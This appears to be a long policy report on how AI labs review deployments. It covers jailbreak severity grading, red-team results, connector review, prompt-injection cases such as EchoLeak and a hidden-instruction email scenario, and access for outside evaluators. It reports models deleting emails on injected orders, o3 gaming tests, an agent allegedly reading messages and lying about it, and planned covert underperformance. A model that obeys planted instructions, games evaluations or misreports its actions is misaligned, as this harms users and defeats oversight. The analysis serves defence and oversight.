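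Graders score a jailbreak on each criterion and add the scores to get a provisional level. They can then raise the level, for example if the lab has no quick fix, but they cannot lower it. The Amazon bypass scores roughly as follows on these criteria.

Capability gain measures how much more an attacker can do with the jailbreak than with existing tools. If Anthropic's comparison is right, the gain was zero, because weaker, publicly available models produced the same results. However, that comparison used the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, so testers would have to try the jailbreak on flaws that only a Mythos-level model can find to learn whether it could unlock more. Anthropic said the jailbreak did not expose any Mythos-level skills.

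Breadth is the number of different tasks the technique works on. Under the draft, a technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero. Amazon's technique worked on several but produced exploit code for only one, so a low score seems fair.

Ease of weaponisation depends on how much work it takes to produce a real attack once the attacker knows the technique. The evidence is mixed. The prompting seems to have taken little skill, but most of the results described flaws that someone would still have had to turn into attacks.

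Discoverability, the last criterion, covers how easily an attacker could learn the technique, so a public dispute over a jailbreak can make the jailbreak more dangerous. The score would have been low while Amazon and the government kept the report to themselves, but it would have risen quickly because public descriptions appeared within a week of the order.

Under the draft, a jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain, the first of four scores, is graded CJS-0 regardless of the other three. If a grader thought the gain was small but real, the other scores would count and the level could be higher. Whoever chooses the existing tools to compare the jailbreak with therefore has a lot of influence over the grade.

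This comparison also changes over time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that discovers Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have been severe. Today it would score zero, because every scanner detects the flaw. This scoring is logical, but a lab has an obvious interest in finding that other companies' models can already do what its own has just done. Anthropic also drafted these rules just after a dispute in which the rules would have supported its position. An outside body should make the comparison, at least when a government is considering an order.

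In September, Anthropic used the proposal's four criteria in its system card for Fable 5.1. In November, the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system, modelled on CVSS, the standard scale for ordinary software vulnerabilities. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope and ease of deployment* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Forum's system largely overlaps with Anthropic's draft. The idea now has the support of an industry body, but it is still a proposal, and it will do little to prevent another dispute like the one in June unless governments use it too.

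Anthropic also opened a channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* praises its terms, which let anyone submit a finding without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and warn other companies whose models have the same weakness. However, the programme does not pay for findings or cover biological weapons. Most labs exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, so a researcher who finds one after launch may have nowhere to send it.

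### When a campaign finds no serious failure

A red team's failure to break a model is stronger evidence of good safeguards when the same team has broken other models. In July 2026, FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it reported that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for less than $300, and that jailbreaking Grok in its weakest area cost only $24. It found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Since FAR.AI's methods worked cheaply on two models, their failure on the other two probably reflects better safeguards.

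An estimate of what an attack would cost is also more useful than a simple pass. A cost above $14,000 will deter a casual attacker, but a criminal gang or a government could easily pay it. A lab that expects well-funded attackers needs a longer and more expensive campaign before finding nothing is much reassurance. "How staged rollouts work" covers the statistical side of this problem.

The meaning of a clean result also depends on how the lab defines its terms. Anthropic found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. Among its outside testers, Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information from only 2 of 200 questions, and 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts without getting anything it could turn into a weapon. But Anthropic describes a critical jailbreak as one that is universal and also easy to discover and use. A universal jailbreak that took experts months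 to develop might not qualify, even though it would still be useful to a hostile intelligence service.

A red-teaming campaign also covers only the harms that the lab chose. For instance, Anthropic's cyber classifiers are not designed to stop ordinary fraud, so even a perfect result in testing them would not show whether the model can be used for scams.

The campaign's main finding about Fable 5 held up, as Anthropic still knew of no universal jailbreak at the end of June. The model went offline over a much narrower failure. Anthropic had expected failures of this kind and was prepared to tolerate them, but the government was not. Labs and governments could avoid some of these disputes by agreeing before a launch on which failures would justify stopping it.

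## How connections to other companies' services are reviewed

Red teams attack a product as the lab built it, but users then connect it to their email, files and company databases. The lab also sends data to suppliers, and other businesses sell its model or build it into their own products. A lab can't inspect all these companies as closely as its own code, so it relies on rules, contracts and limits on what each connection can do.

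| Third party | What reviewers check | Who checks it | Who answers for a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of a connector | Identity, permissions, data returned, actions | The lab, then the customer's administrator or the user | The developer for its own server, the lab for how its model uses the tools |
| Supplier that handles the lab's data | Security, contract, amount of data it receives | The lab's security, privacy and legal staff | The lab to its users, the supplier to the lab |
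| Company that resells or embeds the model | Safeguards, monitoring, the finished product | Both companies | Usually the seller to its customers, the lab for the model |

Contracts and local law settle the details, and more than one company may be liable.

### From submission to listing

Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking models to outside tools. The developer runs an MCP server, a program that gives the model a list of tools and carries out the model's requests. OpenAI calls these connectors "apps" and distributes them in packages called "plugins".

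A small company that sells help-desk software might want its customers to search, answer and delete support tickets from inside ChatGPT or Claude. Under OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements*, the company must verify its identity and publish under the verified name. Anthropic accepts submissions from anyone on a paid Claude plan, with some limits on who can submit for an organisation. It requires verified contact details but no technical test to prove that developers control their web domain. An identity check is weak evidence that the software is safe. It is most useful after something goes wrong, because the lab then knows whom to pursue.

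Reviewers next check what access the connector requests. Normally the user signs in on the help-desk company's own site and approves a list of permissions, and the lab receives a token instead of the password. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* require developers to disclose every permission and request only the necessary ones, so a ticket connector shouldn't also be able to change billing details. According to OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026), the company keeps tokens out of the model's prompts. This makes it harder for an attacker to trick the model into revealing them, though the attacker can still try to trick it into using the access it has.

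Reviewers also check the data that connectors return. OpenAI tells developers to run realistic requests and list every user-related field in the responses, including debugging data. A ticket search might need to return a customer's name and message, but not an internal account number. OpenAI rejects connectors that return types of personal data not listed in their privacy policies. Anthropic bars connectors from extracting data from Claude's memory, chat history or uploaded files, and from collecting unnecessary conversation data, even for logging.

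OpenAI also bans connectors from handling payment card data, protected health information, government identifiers and passwords. That rule is hard to check for a help desk connector, because customers may include any of this information in support tickets. OpenAI's reviewers use a demo account with sample data, which may contain much less of it than real tickets do.

The developer labels each tool to show whether it only reads data or can also change or delete it. Anthropic rejects any tool that mixes reading and writing, so the help-desk company needs separate tools for searching, answering and deleting. Claude can use the labels to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. If the developer wrongly labels the delete tool as read-only, Claude might run it without asking. OpenAI lists wrong labels as a common reason for rejection. It also requires a label for tools that reach the public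 internet or outside recipients, which helps reviewers spot ways data could leave.

Both companies exclude connectors that take certain actions, such as transferring money, from their directories, although OpenAI permits the sale of physical goods.

Much of a connector submission depends on the developer's own assurances. Anthropic asks developers to confirm that they have run every tool themselves and to accept seven policy statements. It then scans the connector automatically and, by default, lists it with a "Community" label. Anthropic may select connectors that are highly useful to Claude users for "Verified" review, in which reviewers test each tool, but it cautions that verification "isn't a security audit".

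Choosing connectors by usefulness means reviewers spend their time where many users will benefit. But a little-used connector to medical records may need closer review than a popular one that finds hiking trails.

OpenAI scans the server and stores a snapshot of its tool descriptions. The developer supplies test prompts with expected answers. OpenAI says it may use automated scans or manual reviews, but it doesn't promise that a person will examine every connector. Neither company offers a faster review on request, so a developer with a fixed launch date has to submit early.

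### Changes after approval

OpenAI periodically compares a connector's current tools with the published ones. It removes deleted tools as soon as it detects the deletion, holds new tools until they pass automated checks, and keeps the old description of a changed tool until the new one passes. These checks cover only the tools' descriptions, while the code behind them runs on the developer's server. OpenAI acknowledges that server changes take effect before a scan can discover or approve them.

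Anthropic lets developers add or change a connector's tools and put them into service without resubmitting the connector, although it says a reviewer must approve a new tagline on the connector's directory page. An older version of Anthropic's *Manage your listing after publishing* said there was "no scheduled re-review". Anthropic has since dropped that wording, and its directory policy now provides for ongoing reviews.

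A package called postmark-mcp, which let AI assistants send email, showed in September 2025 how an attacker could exploit later changes. Koi Security reported that its first 15 versions had worked properly. The next version secretly copied every outgoing message to an address belonging to the developer. People had downloaded the package from a public software library, so it hadn't passed through OpenAI's or Anthropic's directory. But comparing tool descriptions would not have caught the same change on a listed connector's server, because the description would have stayed the same.

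### What the labs leave to users and administrators

OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four permission settings: always ask, allow reading, allow low-risk actions, and allow everything. The last is only available for some apps. Company administrators can also turn off individual actions in many apps.

According to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, new apps are generally off by default for large organisations on the Enterprise plan and on by default for those on the Business plan. Smaller companies are less likely to have security staff, so they may have the greatest need for apps to be off by default. The OpenAI whitepaper adds that when an administrator enables all of an app's read and write actions, ChatGPT also selects a setting that enables any actions the developer adds later. Administrators who want to check new actions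 first must change that setting.

Owners of Claude's Team and Enterprise accounts can set each of a connector's actions to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked", and individual members can't override a restriction. Anthropic advises users to watch for unexpected changes in how a connector's tools behave. Most people using Claude at home won't manage this, though a company with good logs might.

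Users can also add custom connectors that neither lab has vetted. The OpenAI whitepaper tells organisations to treat any data sent to a custom connector as shared with an outside company.

A lab can remove a listed connector that leaks data. OpenAI says it can disable a malicious app immediately and notify affected administrators. Anthropic requires developers to guarantee that their software complies with the law and with its directory policy. An earlier version of Anthropic's terms also required developers to cover claims against Anthropic arising from their servers. Such terms divide the costs between Anthropic and the developer, but they don't settle what a harmed user could claim from either.

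### Why prompt injection is the central risk

In June 2025 the programmer Simon Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for three abilities that are dangerous together: reading private data, reading content that an attacker can influence, and sending information out. An attacker can steal private data from an assistant with all three just by getting instructions into something it reads. The attacker has nowhere to put those instructions if the assistant never reads outside content, and has little to steal if the assistant has no private data.

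Directory review is poorly suited to catching risks that arise when users combine connectors, because the lab reviews each connector individually. An email connector that can only read may be fairly safe alone. If the user adds another connector that can post to public websites, the assistant can read a stranger's email, find a private document and publish it, even though each connector might have deserved to pass its review. An administrator is better placed to spot the combination, so it helps if they review the whole set whenever someone requests a new connector.

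In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security disclosed a vulnerability of this kind, called EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an email containing hidden instructions. When the user later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with private material and put that material in the address of an image. The user's browser would then request the image, sending the data to the attacker without the user clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no affected customers.

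### An email assistant under attack

Suppose an employee asks an AI assistant to summarise the morning's unread email. One message, from a stranger, contains white text on a white background telling the assistant to find the latest contract and forward it to an outside address. For the attack to work, the assistant has to read the message, follow the hidden instructions, find the contract and send it. The table shows what some common controls would do to this attack.

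| Control | Would it stop the attack? | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before reading email | Probably not, because the employee wants the summary and will approve | The approval screen can't reveal what an unread message contains |
| Ask before sending | Yes, if the employee checks the recipient and the attachment | People approve routine requests without reading them |
| Block sending | Yes, for forwarding by email | Data could leave through an image, a link or another connector |
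| Allow only company recipients | Yes, even if the model obeys the attacker | The attacker may control a colleague's account |
| Read only approved senders | Yes, because the assistant never reads the message | An approved sender may forward malicious text |

For an assistant that only summarises email, blocking sending is the best choice because the employee loses nothing. The administrator should also stop the assistant from loading images or opening links at addresses it has constructed itself, which would deal with attacks like EchoLeak. The OpenAI whitepaper describes controls that block links to untrusted destinations.

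An assistant that answers customers has to write to outsiders, so the company can't limit recipients to its own staff. It could let the assistant reply automatically to the person who wrote, with no attachments, and require approval for any new recipient. The approval screen should show the full address and the names of any files. Testers should also try the "cc" and "bcc" fields, since an attacker could get around a limit on the main recipient by adding a hidden one.

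OpenAI's enterprise controls can enforce some of these limits in ordinary code, so the limits hold even when the model is fooled. For example, an administrator can restrict outgoing email to approved domains or let the model search only messages from approved senders.

Confirmation is less dependable, partly because users can turn it off. According to the June 2026 whitepaper, ChatGPT requires confirmation before external write actions. But OpenAI's help page describes an "Allow all actions" setting for some apps, which lets ChatGPT act without further approval. Administrators should therefore check how each app is set.

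### How often the attacks work

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Andy Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition that Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. Participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their rules in 44 simulated settings, such as shopping and finance. More than 60,000 of the attempts succeeded.

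Only about 3% of the competition's attacks succeeded, but when the organisers turned the best ones into a benchmark, nearly every model broke most of the rules it was tested on within 10 to 100 attempts. Larger and more capable models were not reliably harder to attack. The 3% figure covers both requests typed directly to the agents and instructions hidden in content, so it does not measure prompt injection alone.

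In August 2025, Anthropic tested Claude in the Chrome browser on 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. The attacks worked 23.6% of the time without new protections and 11.2% of the time with them. In one case, a malicious email claimed that messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and before the new protections Claude deleted them without asking.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attacks by an adaptive attacker succeeded about 1% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 in browser tests. The tests had changed, so the drop from 11.2% is not a precise measure of progress, but the improvement was probably real because the later attacker was designed to be harder to resist. Anthropic still called 1% a meaningful risk. If an attacker sent an email containing such an attack to 100,000 people whose assistants all read it, a 1% success rate would mean 1,000 successful attacks.

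*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports more recent figures that OpenAI published in October. GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% against direct attempts to override its instructions and 97.13% against indirect ones, which arrive in outside content. If 97.13% is the share of single indirect attacks that failed, about 1 in 35 succeeded.

Sol's 2.87% rate can't be compared directly with the 8.5% that OpenAI estimated for GPT-6 Astra, because the Astra figure allows the attacker 15 attempts. If attempts were independent, a 2.87% chance on each would give an attacker about a 35% chance of succeeding at least once in 15. This doesn't show that Astra is safer than Sol, because the two models faced different attacks. But a success rate means little unless the lab also reports how many attempts the attacker had.

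### Dots and Muse

The newest personal agents have all three abilities on Willison's list. OpenAI launched dots in September 2026. They can schedule meetings, arrange travel and debug computer systems, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. A user gives a dot goals, and it keeps working between conversations, so nobody may be watching when it reads a malicious page.

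OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes the main protections, which are a computer for each dot, custom rules that users can set, and a separate check before a dot acts. The check may be the most valuable because it could stop a harmful action after the dot has been fooled. To judge it, outsiders would need to know how often it misses harmful actions and interrupts harmless ones.

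Since 2 December, dots have also been able to sign in to websites with a user's saved passwords. According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), the user approves the login, and the dot then stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies. OpenAI says the model doesn't see passwords stored in 1Password, a password manager. It also says its defences against instructions hidden in web pages reduce the risk but don't remove it.

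Hiding the password prevents the dot from leaking it, but an attacker may not need it once the dot has signed in. Browser access also bypasses much of the directory review. A connector has a fixed list of labelled tools, whereas a dot signed in to a shop's website might reach the order history, saved addresses and refund forms. Approving a login therefore allows much more than approving one action, and users should probably not give dots access to their bank and main email accounts.

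Meta published a general rule for agents, the "Agents Rule of Two", in October 2025, before it launched its personal agent, Muse. Under the rule, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of three properties: it processes untrusted input, it can access private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. If an agent needs all three, a person should approve its actions, or there should be some other reliable check. This is a good standard for reviewers because they can apply it before running any attacks.

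A personal agent that reads messages from strangers and acts on the user's accounts would need such supervision. TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer's private messages without permission* reports a writer's complaint, which Meta disputes, that Muse browsed their messages without consent and then lied about what it was doing. One disputed case can't establish how often this happens, but reviewers could test for it by denying the agent access to messages, giving it a task that would be easier with them, and checking the access log instead of asking the agent what it did.

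Under its 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, Meta should also have a written privacy review of Muse. The Rule of Two is a public design principle and doesn't include that review's findings.

### Suppliers and the Mixpanel incident

Users who choose a connector rarely know which suppliers handle their data. Before a supplier receives any data, the lab's reviewers should ask what data the supplier needs, how it protects that data, who else will receive the data, and how quickly the supplier must report a breach. The GDPR requires a written contract with any supplier that processes personal data on a company's behalf. The company generally remains answerable to the people whose data is processed, and the supplier can also be liable if it breaks its own duties or ignores the company's instructions.

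OpenAI used the analytics company Mixpanel to study how people used the website for its developer interface. On 9 November 2025, Mixpanel learned that an attacker had broken into part of its systems and copied customer data. Mixpanel gave OpenAI the affected dataset on 25 November, and OpenAI announced the breach the next day.

The data could include developers' names, email addresses, approximate locations and account identifiers. OpenAI said the attacker had not obtained conversations, passwords, access keys or payment details. The company stopped using Mixpanel and began a wider review of its suppliers' security.

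The names and email addresses were still useful to criminals, who could send convincing fake messages to people known to have OpenAI accounts. An analytics company can usually count visits and clicks with a random identifier, so OpenAI might have avoided much of the harm by never sending names and email addresses. That would have protected users better than a longer security questionnaire, because even a careful supplier can be breached.

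Mixpanel gave OpenAI the dataset 16 days after discovering the breach, and OpenAI couldn't tell the affected developers what had leaked until then. Investigators need time to work out what an attacker took, but a supplier contract can require an early warning, followed by details as the investigation continues.

### Companies that resell or embed the model

Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell access to other labs' models, and thousands of smaller businesses build these models into their own products. Before launch, the lab and the seller need to agree on who checks customers' identities, runs the classifiers, watches for misuse and can cut off an account. These arrangements can easily leave gaps. For example, if a cloud company withholds customers' prompts from the lab for privacy reasons, the lab can't use them to detect attacks.

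A reseller may also do its own testing. Amazon, which sells Claude through its cloud service, found the bypass that led to Fable 5's suspension. But a partner can weaken a lab's review, as Microsoft did with its early test of GPT-4 in India.

A business that offers customers a chatbot is usually the first to be held responsible for it. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, rejecting the airline's argument that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot said. The case concerned wrong information rather than security, and it doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but a company that embeds a model would be unwise to assume it can pass every complaint to the lab.

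In March 2023, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Apple had blocked an update to BlueMail, an email app that used OpenAI's technology to help write messages. Apple was worried that the feature could produce material unsuitable for children, and asked the developer, Blix, to restrict the app to users aged 17 and over or add content filtering. Apple approved the update after Blix assured it that the app moderated content. Apple's concern was the text the app might write, so its review could easily have missed an attack hidden in an email the app read.

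## What outside evaluators can see, and for how long

Labs also ask independent organisations to examine their models and safety practices. METR, for example, measures what models can do without human help and reviews labs' risk reports. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers to pursue goals they did not intend. The lab decides what these evaluators can see and for how long, and it usually has some say over what they publish.

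### What an evaluator needs

Evaluators need enough time to design new tests as well as run old ones. Anthropic gave Apollo a checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, then released the model on 5 February. According to the system card, quoted in miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, Apollo expected the experiments it wanted to take a long time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. That was more honest than rerunning old tests and reporting a clean result, which readers might have taken for approval.

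The evaluator also needs the version customers will get, or one very close to it. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, so its results could have missed skills the model gained later. For o3, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys labs' safety practices, that outside evaluators received early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. This arrangement is best because evaluators can build their tests on the early version and repeat them on the final one.

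Evaluators need access to the model with and without its safeguards, and they need to know which safeguards are active. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* reports that Anthropic originally planned to make Fable 5 perform worse, without telling users, when they used it for frontier AI development, but then changed course. Under the original plan, an evaluator using an ordinary account could have greatly underestimated the model's research skills.

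Reasoning records, the text a model writes while working through a task, can show that the model behaved well only because it recognised a test. An evaluator who sees only the final answers would probably miss this. The records are imperfect evidence, especially for a model such as Astra that can control what it writes in them, but they are much better than nothing.

A lab's internal results can include doubts that its public summary leaves out. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of the same report. The central estimate was a speedup of just below two times. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR read the private version, calculated a figure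 of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

Evaluators must also be free to publish what they find and to explain what they could not check. Otherwise, their silence could mean that they found nothing or that the lab objected. Redactions do not always matter much. Lucas Sato of METR said METR's GPT-5 report left out some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, details of a checklist of assurances and some context about an interim report, but that these omissions did not affect its conclusions.

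### Disclosed access periods

The table below shows the access periods that labs or evaluators have disclosed. miclchen gathered them from system cards and evaluators' reports with Claude's help but only spot-checked them, so there may be errors.

| Model and release | Evaluator | Access | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, September 2024 | METR | From 28 August | Ended 9 September, after 12 days |
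| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | From 3 September | Ended 9 September, after 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Not stated | Mostly within one week |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, to an earlier checkpoint | Not stated |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | Not stated | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | From 10 July, four weeks before release | Three weeks |
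| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Apollo Research | Less than a week | Not stated |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | From 4 November | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | From 24 January, 12 days before release | Less than 12 days, with no formal assessment |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, which tests biological risks | Not stated | 8 days, on two checkpoints |

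Evaluators can usually spend only part of their access period testing. Suppose an evaluator receives a model on a Monday, a week before launch. It loses two days to the weekend, one to making its software work with the model, and one to writing up the results, which leaves three days for testing. If the lab sends a new checkpoint on Thursday, the evaluator has to restart some of the tests.

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days (four weeks) is appropriate for most evaluations of the gravest risks. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, says evaluations of substantially new systems often need at least that long. Among the cases with a known start date, only METR's access to GPT-5 could have lasted 20 business days before release, and METR's work took three weeks. Government institutes, covered in the next section, have had similarly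 short access to some models.

These cases may not be typical, because many labs mention outside testing without saying how long it lasted. Labs may prefer to disclose only periods long enough to look adequate, while evaluators have a reason to mention short ones, so it is hard to say whether the undisclosed periods tend to be longer or shorter than these.

### METR's evaluation of o3

In April 2025 METR said it had less time to test o3 and o4-mini than it had for o1. OpenAI's system card says the work took 15 days, while METR wrote that it had "only three weeks". Both figures may refer to the same period, since three weeks contain 15 working days.

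METR expected o3 to score higher with more elicitation, which means improving the prompts and tools to bring out a model's abilities. The model's scores were therefore a lower bound. METR also found that o3 tended to manipulate tests in its own favour. This makes a short evaluation harder to rely on, because someone has to read what the model did to find out whether a high score came from solving the task or from cheating.

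TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that OpenAI denied compromising on safety. "How launch deadlines and competition affect the review" examines the press reports that OpenAI was cutting testing time. METR concluded that testing capabilities before release was not enough by itself to manage the risks.

### The move inside the labs

Evaluators increasingly want to watch how a lab develops and uses a model before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The danger also depends on whether the lab's monitors cover every use of its models and on how staff respond to warnings, neither of which an evaluator can check with only the finished model.

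METR tried a broader approach in early 2026. Four labs gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, along with private information about how the labs used and monitored AI. METR wrote a confidential report for each lab and, after the labs approved what private information it could disclose, published the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a release was coming.

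In September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with nearly the same access as employees, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. Six METR employees have Anthropic equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

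OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Agreement | What the evaluator examines | Access and publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (six people) | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic cannot veto a report, but can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI (six people, four months) | Whether models try to subvert controls, and whether anyone would notice | Two public reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
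| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a further test of monitoring is planned | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run; METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce at OpenAI (six weeks) | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A public report, subject to redactions, with no results about internal-only models |
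| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Anthropic's redaction categories include customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. This right matters because a lab would be embarrassed if its own evaluator called a redaction unjustified.

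OpenAI's agreements give it more control in some respects. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on requests for more access, though Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce will study at least one internal-only model but cannot publish results about it. The full findings will still go to the Safety and Security Committee, the board body that can review OpenAI's release decisions, so people outside management will see them.

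Under an unusual restriction, Apollo can publish information from interviews with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). This helps keep rumors out of what Apollo publishes, but it could also exclude a worried engineer's account of something that left no written record. Apollo can still disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement and explain how this limits its conclusions.

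Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This delay is standard practice for security flaws, since early publication would help attackers. It is harder to justify for a finding that nobody could exploit, such as a flawed alignment test, especially if OpenAI is about to rely on that test to release a model.

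Researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz agreed that it did not meet Altman's pledge, but welcomed the choice of evaluators and their planned work. Both points are fair, because Apollo and METR will see training data or records that a tester with ordinary access would never get, but only within limits that OpenAI helped to set.

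### The first results

OpenAI's agreements are too recent for the evaluators to have produced a full report. Transluce's six-week period was due to start in early December, and Apollo's four-month period runs into 2027.

METR has published more from inside Anthropic. It worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

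METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see where the gaps are but can't check whether METR interpreted the missing evidence correctly.

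This assessment is not a good test of the arrangement that Anthropic announced in October. METR began it two months before the announcement, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in it. The October arrangement allows redactions only in narrow categories. A later report under those terms should show whether they make a difference.

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, had argued in September for publishing as much of the underlying evidence as possible. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that outsiders should have to trust evaluators' honesty, but not their judgement on hard scientific questions. Publishing evidence also makes it harder for a lab to hire a friendly evaluator, because other scientists can see whether the work was good. Readers of the redacted assessment have to trust the evaluators'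 judgement as well as their honesty.

### Whether the evaluators are independent

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

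In METR's case, payment is a smaller problem than access. METR took no money from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of the models for the assessment. Transluce likewise accepts no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment. But an evaluator that specialises in frontier models needs access to them, and its reputation depends partly on labs continuing to grant it. An evaluator could therefore worry about losing access even if no lab threatened to withdraw it.

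So far, this worry does not seem to have silenced METR. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic had not adequately supported a conclusion in its February Risk Report, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Neither review called for Anthropic to withdraw a model, so these disagreements reveal little about how a lab would treat an evaluator whose findings threatened a major launch.

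Evaluators that are also commercial partners may be less independent. Anthropic has also chosen the consultancy Accenture as an embedded evaluator, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so it has a commercial interest in AI being widely used. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's work for OpenAI looked a lot like contract work. Such work may still make models safer, but it gives outsiders weaker evidence than an assessment written for the public.

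Some evaluations come too late to affect a release. METR published its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026) on 12 March, five weeks after the model's launch. METR's review of Anthropic's models as they stood on 15 July came out on 5 November. A late review can still correct the record and improve the next assessment, and it may matter for a model the lab keeps using internally. But a lab shouldn't present an unfinished review as a reason to trust a launch. For GPT-5, METR gave OpenAI preliminary results on 1 August, six days before release, which left at least some time to act on them.

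### Why labs limit access

Anthropic says some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing and training. It redacted METR's assessment to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a safety reason as well as a commercial one, because a rival that learned how Anthropic had sped up its research could do the same. But it also gives a lab grounds to hide the most important evidence, because evidence of faster AI research will often reveal how to speed it up.

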